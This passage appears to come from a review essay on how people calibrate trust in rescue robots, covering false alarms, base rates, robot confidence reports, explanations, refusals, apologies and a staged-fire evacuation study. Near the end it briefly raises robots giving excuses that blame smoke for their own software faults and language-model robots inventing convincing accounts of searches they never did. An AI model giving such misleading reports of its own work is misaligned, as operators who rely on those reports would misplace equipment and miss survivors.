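|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle because its gripper had not opened | −3.40 |
| Froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin | +0.19 |

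The robot never put the bottle in the bin, but people lost more confidence when it fumbled or froze than when it smoothly handled the wrong object. When it handled the flask, 42 per cent thought it had succeeded. The evidence that the five failures differed in their effect on confidence is weak. The probability of seeing differences this large by chance was 3.4 per cent, but correcting for multiple tests raised it to 6.8 per cent, above the researchers' threshold of 5 per cent.

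If the pattern holds in rescue work, operators will be too forgiving of errors that a robot makes smoothly. For example, a ground robot will look clumsy if it drops a block, but skilled if it neatly removes one that supports the stairs, until the stairs fall. People who know the job well may be harder to fool because they can easily recognise the wrong block.

### Alerts and silence

The experiments so far count all errors together. For a robot that looks for people or threats, researchers need to separate misses from false alarms, because each should change a different habit. In research on alarms, compliance means acting on an alert, for example by looking at a photograph a drone has flagged. False alarms give an operator reason to comply less. Misses give the operator less reason to rely on silence, that is, to assume that no alert means no danger and get on with other work.

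*More Than Trust* (Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues, 2024) defines compliance more broadly, as a positive response to any request or recommendation from a system, and notes that researchers often treat it as a measure of trust. Compliance is a poor measure of trust when checking is easy. An operator may look at every flagged photograph because each takes ten seconds, while expecting most to be empty.

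Hancock and colleagues found little evidence about false alarms from robots, so most of what researchers know about them comes from simulated aircraft and warning aids. *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Dixon and Wickens, 2006) reports two experiments with 32 and 24 people, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures, with an aid to warn them of failures. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, which suggests that people had begun to disregard the warnings. Misses by the aid were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, presumably because people were checking the gauges themselves.

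Acting on an aid's warnings and relying on its silence are not fully independent habits. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley gave 32 students a tracking task and a monitoring task with a warning aid. Frequent misses reduced only reliance on the aid's silence, while frequent false alarms reduced both habits and harmed overall performance more. False alarms may be more noticeable, leading people to regard the whole aid as poor.

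The operator's ability to divide attention may also matter. Chen and Terrence (2009) had people act as a gunner and a robot operator at once, with an imperfect aid for recognising targets. False alarms did more harm to people who considered themselves good at controlling their attention, and misses did more harm to those who did not. One explanation is that people who can handle both tasks look for targets themselves and gain little from an aid that keeps interrupting them, while the others depend on its alerts. If so, a fire department shouldn't use an average result to choose one alarm setting for all its operators.

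### When people are rare in the pictures

False alarms can outnumber true alerts even when a detector is good. Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of a disaster area, and five of them each show a different person. Its software flags 95 per cent of the photographs with a person in them and 1 per cent of the empty ones:

true alerts: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alerts: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

chance that an alert is true: 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 99.95) = 4.5 per cent

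The operator gets about 5 true alerts and 100 false ones. An alert raises the probability that a photograph shows a person from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 22, while a photograph without an alert has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of showing someone. At ten seconds each, checking the 105 alerts takes less than 18 minutes, and checking all 10,000 photographs would take almost 28 hours. The software is therefore well worth using if the operator checks the alerts on a screen, though it would be a poor guide if a crew had to dig after every alert. An operator who sees mostly false alerts could easily miss this benefit and conclude that the software is useless.

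The share of alerts that are true depends on both the detector and the number of people there are to find. If 500 of the 10,000 photographs showed people, the same software would produce 475 true alerts and 95 false ones, so 83 per cent of its alerts would be true. The software would seem to get much worse to an operator who moved from a crowded site to a deserted one, although its competence had not changed.

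The operator learns mostly about the detector's false-alarm rate, because almost 10,000 photographs are empty and there are only five people to find. A weaker detector that finds 60 per cent of people and has the same false-alarm rate would produce about 3 true alerts and 100 false ones, so the operator would see about 103 alerts instead of 105. Even if the operator later learned that there had been five people, they could not reliably tell the two detectors apart, because the weaker one would find at least four of the five in about a third of such searches. To learn the detection rate, the operator needs results from a test with many photographs of people, taken in similar conditions.

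An operator's impression also depends on what they count. Under the equally weighted running tally described earlier, with α and β both starting at 2, an operator who counts only alerts would end with a trust of about 0.06, while one who counts every correctly handled photograph, including the empty ones, would end with 0.99. The low figure doesn't reflect how useful the software is for narrowing a search, and the high one doesn't reflect how often it misses people.

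A supplier could make the alerts look better by setting a stricter threshold. If this halved the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent but lowered the detection rate to 80 per cent, the operator would see about 4 true alerts and 50 false ones in each set of 10,000 photographs. The share of true alerts would rise from 4.5 to 7.4 per cent, but the software would miss an average of one person in each set, up from one in every four sets.

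Too many false alarms can also lead operators to miss people, if they stop checking every alert. With the original software, an operator who checked a random half of the alerts would find 47.5 per cent of the people. The stricter version would do better if it kept the operator checking every alert. The best threshold therefore depends partly on how operators react, which a test of the software alone can't measure.

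### Whether failures weigh more than successes

Researchers often say that people lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, describe two earlier experiments that seem to show this. In a 1992 experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, trust rose gradually over 60 trials but fell sharply after pump faults on trials 26 and 40. In a 2012 experiment, trust fell sharply when one or two failures interrupted about 20 successes.

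Someone who expects success will find a failure more surprising than another success, so a sharp fall in trust doesn't by itself show that people overweight failures. After 20 successes in a row, a failure would move the equally weighted tally 11 times as far as another success would.

Yang and colleagues tested the claim with more frequent failures. Their 75 participants studied 150 pictures, then tried to pick the one they had seen from each of 40 pairs. After each first choice, a decision aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time gave them advice. They then made a final choice, learned whether it was right and rated their trust. Failures again changed trust more than successes did. But even the least reliable aid succeeded more often than it failed, so failures were still more surprising, and some of the difference could be a reasonable response to that surprise.

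The experiment also showed that the effect of good or bad advice on trust depended on whether people's own answers were right. People lost more trust after bad advice if their final answer was wrong. They gained more trust after good advice if their first choice had been wrong. There was weaker evidence that bad advice reduced trust more when their first choice had been right.

For a search team, this would mean that a drone loses more trust for overlooking someone who dies than for overlooking someone whom a passing crew happens to find, even though the drone's skill is the same in both cases. It would also gain more trust by finding a person in a room the operator had dismissed than by confirming a person the operator had already seen. These are only predictions for rescue work, because the memory task had no robot and little at stake. Researchers could test them by varying whether a backup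 crew finds the dummy.

Later successes can restore much of the lost confidence. In the robot-arm experiment, a failed attempt followed at once by a success in the same video left people about as confident as a success alone. Participants who had seen only a failure regained their confidence after watching two successful attempts. This seems to conflict with the slalom experiment, in which people were slow to return to autonomous mode, possibly because people betting on the arm saw its later successes whichever way they bet, while an operator who has taken over no longer sees the robot work on its own. A short trial in a safe part of the building would let the operator see the robot succeed.

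People may also judge a robot's reliability too soon. In an experiment reported in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024), people watched a simulated robot arm in virtual reality and judged its reliability before they had enough evidence. Even ten successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four, as calculated earlier.

Reactions to errors also differ from person to person. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) sorted people who used an automated threat detector into three groups by how their trust changed. The "disbelievers" were the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly. Guo and Yang had earlier found that this group's trust was very low whatever the drones did. A model based on personal characteristics predicted people's groups with 70 per cent accuracy. A department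 could use such a model to decide who needs extra practice with a detector, but it would misclassify about three people in ten.

### The operator's confidence in their own skill

An operator deciding whether to take over compares the robot's ability with their own, and can misjudge either. In the earlier worked example, where taking over deducted 3 points, the operator should delegate if the robot's chance of success is no more than 20 percentage points below their own. Suppose an operator would succeed 70 per cent of the time by hand but believes the figure is 90 per cent. They will delegate only if they think the robot will succeed at least 70 per cent of the time, when 50 per cent would be enough. Even if they judge the robot perfectly, they will take over from one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and earn an average of 2.5 points instead of 4.

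A robot's mistakes during a mission can change both people's trust in the robot and their confidence in themselves. In the slalom experiment, drops in the robot's reliability affected people's opinions of their own performance, and Desai and colleagues found that people's trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) accordingly model the two together in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*.

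An odd result from Kaniarasu and colleagues may have the same cause. Among people who changed mode after a warning, those who had let more warnings build up reported less trust in the robot but spent more of the run in full autonomy. Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's errors from their own, and so settled for the easier way of driving. A simpler possibility is that people who used autonomous mode more would have met more errors and heard more warnings, because the planned errors happened in that mode. Logging each error with the control mode in use would help researchers choose between these explanations and let operators see which mistakes were their own.

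## Laboratory missions in which the robot explains itself

An operator may overlook a robot's errors or mistake them for good work. The robot could help by reporting what its sensors detected, how confident it is, or why it has changed its plan. Supporters argue that such explanations help the operator accept the robot's good advice and reject its bad advice. Sceptics object that explanations may increase the operator's trust without improving their judgement of the robot's skill. Because a rise in trust is compatible with both views, better evidence comes from which advice people follow, and from whether a false or random explanation has the same effect as a true one.

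### A scout with a faulty camera

*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes an online simulation in which a person and a robot search a town of eight buildings. The robot scans each building with a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then reports that it is safe or dangerous. The person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on or taking off the gear takes about 30 seconds, and time is limited. If the person enters a dangerous building without gear, they die and the team has to start the town again.

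Each participant completed three missions with the same robot. A high-ability robot was always right. A low-ability robot had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), a follow-up by the same researchers with 140 people, compared three kinds of message. Some robots gave only their verdict. Others added their observations, such as that the camera had detected no gunmen and the microphone had picked up a friendly conversation. The rest added a confidence figure, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

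| Robot and message | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, verdict only | 4.31 | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Low ability, observations | 6.07 | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Low ability, confidence | 6.15 | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| High ability, verdict only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 77.4% |
| High ability, observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 91.7% |
| High ability, confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 94.7% |

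Both kinds of explanation from the low-ability robot significantly improved all three measures. With the high-ability robot, explanations made no significant difference.

The trust ratings alone suggest that explanations made calibration worse. Without explanations, people trusted the good robot about two points more than the faulty one. With confidence figures, the difference was only 0.03 points, although the camera was equally faulty in both cases.

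People's decisions suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7 per cent, so anyone who followed all its advice would have been right about 83 per cent of the time. People who heard only the verdict did worse than that, and people who received explanations did better. The paper also reports how often people followed the low-ability robot's advice: 74.2 per cent of the time with the verdict only, 81.5 per cent with observations and 84.6 per cent with confidence figures. Combining these numbers gives an estimate of which advice they rejected:

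| Message from the low-ability robot | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 43% | 22% |
| Observations | 66% | 9% |
| Confidence | 72% | 4% |

These figures are approximate, because people who died in the mission searched the town again, which may have changed the share of wrong advice they received. But they suggest that explanations improved calibration from one building to the next. People who received explanations followed the robot more often overall and also caught more of its mistakes.

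Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the explanations made it more useful. That is reasonable if people were rating the robot and its warnings together. But an operator might wrongly conclude from such a rating that the camera works, and then use it for a job where the robot gives no warning.

Confidence figures also made people feel they understood how the low-ability robot reached its decisions, though a percentage contains no information about that. People given the figures rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.66 for people who heard only the verdict. The figures could help someone choose when to wear the gear, but only the observations could help them work out that the camera needed repair.

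In the earlier experiment, conducted in 2015, 121 people worked with robots that either gave only a verdict or added their observations and the likely consequences of wearing gear or not. Explanations from the low-ability robot raised people's rating of their own understanding from 4.2 to 5.0, but did not significantly change their trust or how many missions they completed. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who knew the camera might miss gunmen still did not know whether to spend time on the gear. Their suggestion doesn't explain why similar messages helped so much in the later experiment. The benefit of listing observations is therefore uncertain, and the evidence for confidence figures comes from only 19 people who received them from the faulty robot.

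### How a robot can estimate its own chance of success

The scouting robot calculated its confidence by combining its sensor readings with assumptions about how reliable each sensor was. In an invented example, half of all buildings are dangerous. The microphone picks up hostile talk in 80 per cent of dangerous buildings and 20 per cent of safe ones. A working camera shows no gunmen in 10 per cent of dangerous buildings and 90 per cent of safe ones. If the robot hears hostile talk but sees nobody, it calculates:

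dangerous: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04

safe: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09

confidence that the building is safe: 0.09 ÷ (0.04 + 0.09) = 69 per cent

If both sensors had indicated that the building was safe, the figure would have been 97 per cent, so 69 per cent is a useful hint that something is wrong. But if the camera is broken and never shows anyone, its picture is worthless, and the microphone alone gives only a 20 per cent chance that the building is safe. The robot's figure is then far too high because its software calculates it as if the camera worked.

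A robot can also simulate a task to predict whether it will complete it. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, did this for a simulated robot that drove across a grid. Before each drive, the software simulated the route 100 times. A run gained 100 points for reaching the goal, and lost 100 for falling into a crater and one for each move. The software then compared the runs that scored above zero with those that scored below zero.

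Suppose that 80 of the runs reach the goal in 30 moves, scoring 70 points each, and 20 end in a crater after 15 moves, scoring −115. The average gain and loss per run are:

gain: 0.8 × 70 = 56

loss: 0.2 × 115 = 23

A simple way to convert these into a score between −1 and 1 is to divide their difference by their sum, which gives 33 ÷ 79, or 0.42. On the scale that Conlon and colleagues used, the operator would read that the robot had "good" confidence in reaching the goal. Outside an experiment, the operator would choose the threshold, for example by counting any drive longer than ten minutes as a failure.

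*A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) also uses simulated outcomes to find the point where the robot is most likely to fail. At the apartment block, this could be more useful than a percentage, because an operator who expects trouble on the second landing can leave the robot alone until it gets there.

A forecast made before a task can go out of date when debris falls or smoke thickens. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a later paper from the same line of research, describes a robot that compares its predicted and actual positions every second. The software adds up the predicted probabilities of all positions less likely than the actual one. If the robot expected to be five metres along its path, with a standard deviation of one metre, but has covered only three, the total is about 0.05. If the total is below a chosen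 threshold, it counts as a surprise and the robot simulates the rest of the task again.

In simulated trials, each check for surprises took about 0.003 seconds, while each new forecast took 46 seconds on average. A more sensitive threshold made the forecasts more accurate but used more computing time. Faster computers would shorten the wait. Even without a new forecast, a surprise could prompt the operator to look at the camera.

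This approach suits driving better than searching. A robot blocked by an unexpected wall soon falls behind its predicted position. But a drone that overlooks a survivor gets the same reading as it would from an empty room, so it detects no error and its confidence stays high. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) adds a second estimate of whether the robot's forecast is correct. To learn when its search forecasts are wrong, a robot would still need test results that include people it had missed.

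### What people do with stated confidence

Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide the simulated robot past craters and debris. They could steer it themselves, let it drive, or give up on a drive. Failing cost more of their bonus than giving up, and each move they made by hand cost a little too. Some robots reported the calculated forecast, while others reported a confidence level that the software had picked at random. Everyone also did some drives without any report.

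The robot's calculated forecasts significantly reduced failures compared with no report. Some of the improvement may have come from people giving up more often, which was sensible when the route was hopeless. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability rose slightly, but not significantly. These results support having robots explain themselves, since people made better decisions without trusting the robot much more.

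The random reports support the objection. People tended to steer when the report was unfavourable and let the robot drive when it was favourable, whether or not the report was accurate. They could do little to check it beforehand because most of the map was dark. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a forecast, but not that they can recognise an inaccurate one.

Even the calculated forecasts may have reflected the difficulty of the route more than the robot's driving ability. Some of the robots made half their moves at random, but the simulations, as the paper describes them, assumed good driving. If so, a robot that drove badly would still have reported high confidence on an easy route. In a second online study, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (2022), Conlon and colleagues found that the robot's self-assessment improved performance and people's choices about when to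 let it drive, and this time it also increased trust.

An experiment at Arizona State University came closer to rescue work. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022) describes a simulated building collapse in which 66 volunteers directed a robot to victims. A trained experimenter secretly played the robot. For each victim, it recommended no action, a first-aid kit, a medical team or an evacuation, and the volunteer made the final decision. The robot was right 70 per cent of the time, and the experimenters told the volunteers so beforehand.

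The thesis's abstract states that trust was higher when the robot reported its confidence, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.34 with confidence information and 5.20 without it in the first mission, and 5.14 and 5.09 in the second. In an unplanned analysis of the missions with confidence information, trust was higher when the robot presented its information as graphics rather than text. This result might be worth testing again, but many volunteers rushed through the questionnaires.

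Reliance hardly changed either. Volunteers followed between 69.7 and 72.4 per cent of the recommendations, with or without confidence information. Wolff interprets this as good calibration because the robot was right 70 per cent of the time. But calibration depends on which recommendations people follow, as in the scouting experiment. A volunteer who followed 70 per cent of the recommendations at random would match the robot's accuracy rate but would also accept 70 per cent of the bad ones.

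The confidence figures could not have helped volunteers make that choice, because the experimenters randomised the figure for each victim. A recommendation with 90 per cent confidence was no more likely to be right than one with 50 per cent. The figures averaged 70 per cent over a mission, but volunteers already knew this average, so they learned nothing new about the robot's skill from the figures. The lack of a clear effect on reliance is therefore not evidence that informative confidence figures would also have no effect.

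### Explaining a change of plan

A robot may also lose its operator's trust by doing something sensible but unexpected. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) studied this with 82 people, mostly students, in a virtual military mission. Participants followed a four-legged robot to a place where a helicopter would drop supplies, counting possible bombs on the way. In training, the robot crossed a river by a bridge, but in the mission itself it turned off the planned route before the river came into view.

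The robot gave half the participants spoken updates and explained that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up. For the others, it changed route without speaking. At the end, half of each group learned that the detour had saved two minutes, and the other half learned that quicksand had blocked the way and the mission had failed.

Just after the turn, people rated the robot that explained itself 1.2 points higher for trustworthiness than the silent one, on a seven-point scale. Trust in the silent robot had fallen, while trust in the other had held steady. By the end of the mission, the gap had narrowed to 0.8 points, and reaching the goal mattered more than explanation. People whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Outcome affected trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained itself.

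In the failed missions, the robot's explanation was partly wrong because the riverbed had not fully dried out. Participants could not see the river when they heard the explanation, so the explanation kept their trust steady whether it was right or wrong. The later failure lowered their trust, but the mistaken explanation didn't seem to lower it further. However, with only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest further drop.

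The silent robot gave no spoken updates at all, so some of the benefit could have come from hearing a voice. Kox and colleagues consider this unlikely because the updates made no difference in training, when everything went to plan. But a voice might reassure people only when something unexpected happens. Testing a robot that announced "turning right" without giving a reason would separate the effect of the voice from the effect of the explanation.

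The explanations did not increase people's workload or make them worse at counting the possible bombs. But participants had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would have stopped them from taking over. Kox and colleagues agree with an earlier proposal that a robot should ask permission before departing from a plan, or that the team should decide beforehand when it may do so. Either rule would let an operator object to the new route before the robot took it.

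### When a robot refuses to help

If the operator at the apartment block calls the ground robot to a blocked door and it doesn't come, the robot may be stuck, which is a problem of skill. It may be following priorities that the operator doesn't share, which people often interpret as a lack of goodwill or integrity. Or it may be doing something more urgent for the team. All three look the same from another floor, but the operator should send another robot in the first case, change the robot's orders in the second and wait in the third.

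*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a computer game to study a robot that declines to help. Each of the 38 players searched a burning building with a robot and put out fires, some of which needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot declined for 30 seconds to help with a shared fire because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. The robot told half the players "I'm busy" and told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

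Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game:

| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell sharply in both groups, so the explanation did little to reduce the immediate disappointment. The explanation seems to have helped later, once the robot had returned and was cooperating again. At the end, the difference in trust between the groups was statistically significant.

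A longer questionnaire gave weaker support. Average scores fell by 6.4 points out of 100 in the "I'm busy" group and 5.8 points in the explanation group. Webb and colleagues stress that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the drops are too similar for this to be good evidence that the messages had different effects.

Ratings on two individual questions, whether the robot had integrity and whether it acted as part of the team, rose in the explanation group and fell in the other. The robot had been working well until it refused, and the short message gave no sign of a fault. Some players apparently took the refusal as a lack of commitment, much like the participant in the earlier rover exercise who complained that a robot had not come to help.

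To find out which interpretation a player had in mind, a researcher would need to ask separately whether the robot could have helped and whether it should have. The robot at the apartment block could prevent some of the confusion by saying why it is delayed. The operator could then send another machine if the slab is too heavy for the robot's arm, or wait if the robot is moving a casualty.

The game does not answer the objection to explanation, because players could not check what the robot said about the evacuation. A false claim about a casualty might have restored trust just as well. "I'm busy" is also curt, so some of the difference could be due to politeness. Comparing a true explanation, a false one and a polite refusal without a reason would show how much each restores trust, especially if players could later find out whether there had been a casualty.

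### Apologies and excuses

After a robot violates people's trust, it can try to repair that trust by apologising, promising to do better, denying the failure or explaining it. A 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert, which Webb and colleagues cite, found mixed results for all four strategies. In Esterwood and Robert's experiment with repeated violations, no strategy fully restored people's belief in the robot's integrity, possibly because the robot failed again before people had recovered from the previous failure.

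Whether a robot regains trust after a failure seems to depend partly on what people think caused it. According to Webb and colleagues, a 2019 experiment by Sebo and others found that an apology can help when people attribute the error to a lack of competence. In a 2024 navigation experiment by Bai and Chen, the robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several reasons. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed outside circumstances and least when it admitted a failure of integrity.

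That result gives a designer who wants to maximise trust an incentive to have the drone attribute every missed survivor to smoke, even when its software was at fault. The operator might then keep using the drone in clear rooms, where it would go on missing people. An accurate report that smoke had blinded the camera would help the operator decide where to use the drone next.

An apology alone contains no such information. It may be considerate and keep a team working together, but a drone that apologises for missing someone is no better at finding the next person. In the coin-hunting game, promises of compensation raised trust in a robot that went on finding nothing. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for a "good enough" level of trust rather than full recovery, partly to avoid overtrust. If the failure revealed a real weakness, people should trust the robot less than they did before.

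Timing also affects whether a robot can repair trust. In a simulated evacuation that Robinette, Howard and Wagner reported in 2015, apologies, promises and added reasons helped when the robot gave them later, as it asked people to trust it again in the emergency, but not when it gave them immediately after its mistake. Webb and colleagues had their robot explain its refusal during the violation, to make trust more likely to recover. If a rescue robot explains itself early, the operator may still be able to check the explanation or send help, but the robot may need to repeat it when it next asks for the operator's trust.

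### Robots that speak through language models

The robots in these experiments used fixed sentences or templates. Robots that speak through large language models can answer follow-up questions and describe their reasons fluently. Kox and colleagues hope that these conversations will help people understand a robot's decisions, and cite a study in which adding a language model to a robot contributed to greater trust. But a robot's skill at describing how to lift a slab is not evidence that it can lift one.

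*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a systematic review of robots that use language models, concludes that the models often worsen overtrust and overreliance. It identifies a particular danger when a robot appears confident but the system is uncertain or has invented something. For example, an operator who asks why a drone marked a room as empty might get a convincing account of a careful search, even if the camera never covered the far corner.

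However, people do not always respond well to friendly speech. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) analysed more than 2,000 exchanges between 115 people and language models without robot bodies. A model that was very friendly but not competent seemed less human and frustrated people more. People were more forgiving of Manor and colleagues' robot dog, which did not speak. In interviews, 68 per cent of the students who had worked with the attentive but incompetent dog described high trust in it.

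The difference may lie in what people wanted from each machine. People use a chatbot for its answers, so friendly but useless ones get in the way. A robot's manner is separate from its physical work, and people may give it credit for trying. If so, results from chatbots could underestimate how much a pleasant voice would help an incompetent rescue robot.

None of this evidence shows directly that fluent speech makes people believe in physical skills a robot lacks. To test this, researchers could give the same robot arm either short status messages or a language model, keep its success rate the same, and ask people how many of its next ten lifts will succeed. If predictions were higher for the fluent version and exceeded the true rate, that would be a sign of overtrust. The language model should not have information about the arm that the short messages leave out, since that might give people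 a good reason to change their predictions.

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that explanations from language models can be wordy and disrupt an interaction, especially in a group. It notes that a robot can be easier to understand when it explains itself through its body. At the apartment block, a robot that points its camera at the blocked door may be more helpful than one that describes the door over a crowded radio channel.

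An operator can better judge a robot's account of its own skill by also seeing its record. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) asked people to consider letting a robot arm do jobs in their home. In its example, the robot estimates that it can pour corn successfully eight times in ten. Its record shows that it poured milk successfully in three of five attempts, and once knocked over the carton and could not pick it up.

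Five attempts are too few to estimate the robot's success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. But the description of the failure gives the operator something specific to watch for, and the number of attempts shows how little evidence supports the robot's estimate.

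## Staged exercises alongside real robots

Most participants in the experiments so far judged a robot while sitting at a screen. They could not smell smoke, and they did not have to walk to the other end of a building to check the robot's work. In staged exercises, people move through a real space with real robots during an invented emergency. These exercises are expensive and involve few people, but some of their results contradict those of the screen-based experiments.

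### Following a robot that has just got lost

The best-known exercise is a staged fire that the roboticist Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech reported in 2016. The volunteers thought they were there to follow a robot to a meeting room, fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. The World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016) says the robot led some volunteers into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. While the volunteers read behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was directing them away from both the route they had come in by and a marked emergency exit.

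All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just watched it get lost. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) also counts the smaller follow-up trials, which used other kinds of failure. Across all the trials, 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it. Robinette gave R&D World a count that differs by one person. Of all 42 volunteers, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit.

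The group had expected many people to refuse, because people in its virtual evacuations had done so. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online workers to find their way out of two simulated mazes, and let them choose before each one whether to use a guide robot. In one version, 106 people played for a bonus of up to $1, which shrank if they were slow. In the other, 129 people had to imagine an emergency they would survive only if they got out in time. In the first maze, the robot either went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

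| Experiment | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used the robot again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual maze, for money | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |
| Virtual maze, as an emergency | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Staged fire, main experiment | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

In both virtual versions, bad guidance cut the number of people who said they trusted the robot by 53 per cent. Use of the robot fell almost as far in the emergency version, but in the money version many people kept using it after they had stopped trusting it. Some were curious, some hoped it would do better next time, and some thought poor help was better than none. Whether the robot had wandered or stopped made no clear difference, although the wandering robot eventually reached the exit.

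People could also take a long time to notice that a robot had failed. In pilot tests, one robot searched every part of the maze except the part with the exit, and then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

A sample of 13 is small, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between the virtual and physical results. If each person had a 70 per cent chance of following a robot that had got lost, as in the money version, all 13 would follow it in about one experiment in 100. At the emergency version's rate of 52 per cent, that would happen in about one in 5,000. Still, 13 out of 13 is compatible with a population in which one person in five would refuse.

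The contrast between a maze and an office does not fully explain the difference. Wagner and colleagues describe a later virtual experiment in which a robot led people to a meeting room by a roundabout route before an emergency began, much as in the staged fire. Far fewer people then followed it than followed a robot that had gone straight there.

### Why they followed

Wagner and colleagues had based their prediction on a simple account of risk:

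risk = loss if the robot guides badly × chance that it will

On this account, a person follows the robot only if they find the risk acceptable. A robot that has just got lost should seem more likely to fail again, and so riskier to follow. Some explanations for why people didn't act this way involve different parts of the risk calculation, while others suggest that people made no such calculation.

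If volunteers didn't believe the fire was real, the exercise would make the loss of trust in the robot look smaller. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. This is hard to avoid because ethics rules prevent researchers from putting people in a real fire. But there was little at stake in the money maze either, and 30 per cent of people there gave up on the bad robot. People in the staged fire also followed the robot whether or not they later called the experiment realistic. Disbelief may have made people more willing to follow the robot, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

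The volunteers may also have thought the earlier mistake was irrelevant. Wagner and colleagues doubt this because most of the volunteers had noticed the mistake. But a person can notice that a robot is bad at leading the way to a meeting room and still expect it to know where the exit is. Soh and colleagues found that people carry less trust from one task to another when the tasks seem different. A researcher could test this explanation by asking volunteers, before the alarm, how well they expected the robot to do in an evacuation.

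Stress might also explain the volunteers' behaviour. Earlier research suggests that people in emergencies become passive and accept most instructions, perhaps because of stress hormones. But this fits poorly with the volunteers who said they felt safe. Stress might explain some people's behaviour and disbelief other people's, but both are unlikely to apply to the same person. A heart-rate monitor would help to tell the two apart.

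The idea that people saw no alternative has better support. Many said they had not noticed the exit sign and had looked almost entirely at the robot. They knew they could leave the way they had come in, but the smoke may have made that route look worse. In the virtual mazes, everyone was asked outright whether they wanted the robot and was told that about half of people survived without it. This difference could explain much of the gap. If people in the staged fire did see no alternative, their behavior would also be weaker evidence of trust, because Wagner and colleagues' own definition of trust requires a person to have a choice.

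The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggested at the time that the robot had become an "authority figure". The label on its side can't have been enough to give it that authority, because the robot in the virtual emergency also carried evacuation signs and waved its arms, and half of the people it had failed still abandoned it. Being in the same room as people may add to a robot's authority. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the bin when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it gave the instruction over video. In another, a robot asked people to let it into a locked dormitory. Fifteen people thought it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway, so they complied without being confident in the robot. In the staged fire, the authority could also have come from the university, if volunteers assumed that the experimenters would not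 let a robot lead them into danger.

When the researchers later asked people whether they trusted the robot, 81 per cent said that following it showed they did. Wagner and colleagues suspect that people inferred this answer from what they had just done. Wagner (2024), in *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, still concludes that people tend to overtrust evacuation robots. The fire shows that people will follow a robot they have reason to doubt, but it is less clear whether they believed it was competent. Repeating the exercise with the virtual version's question, "do you want the robot to guide you?", would be a good test.

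The result applies more to evacuees than to operators, because an evacuee cannot take control of the robot. At the apartment block, the operator should not count on residents to notice that a ground robot is leading them the wrong way down the stairs, so somebody who can see the robot's position on a map has to stop it.

### Trusting a robot on first meeting

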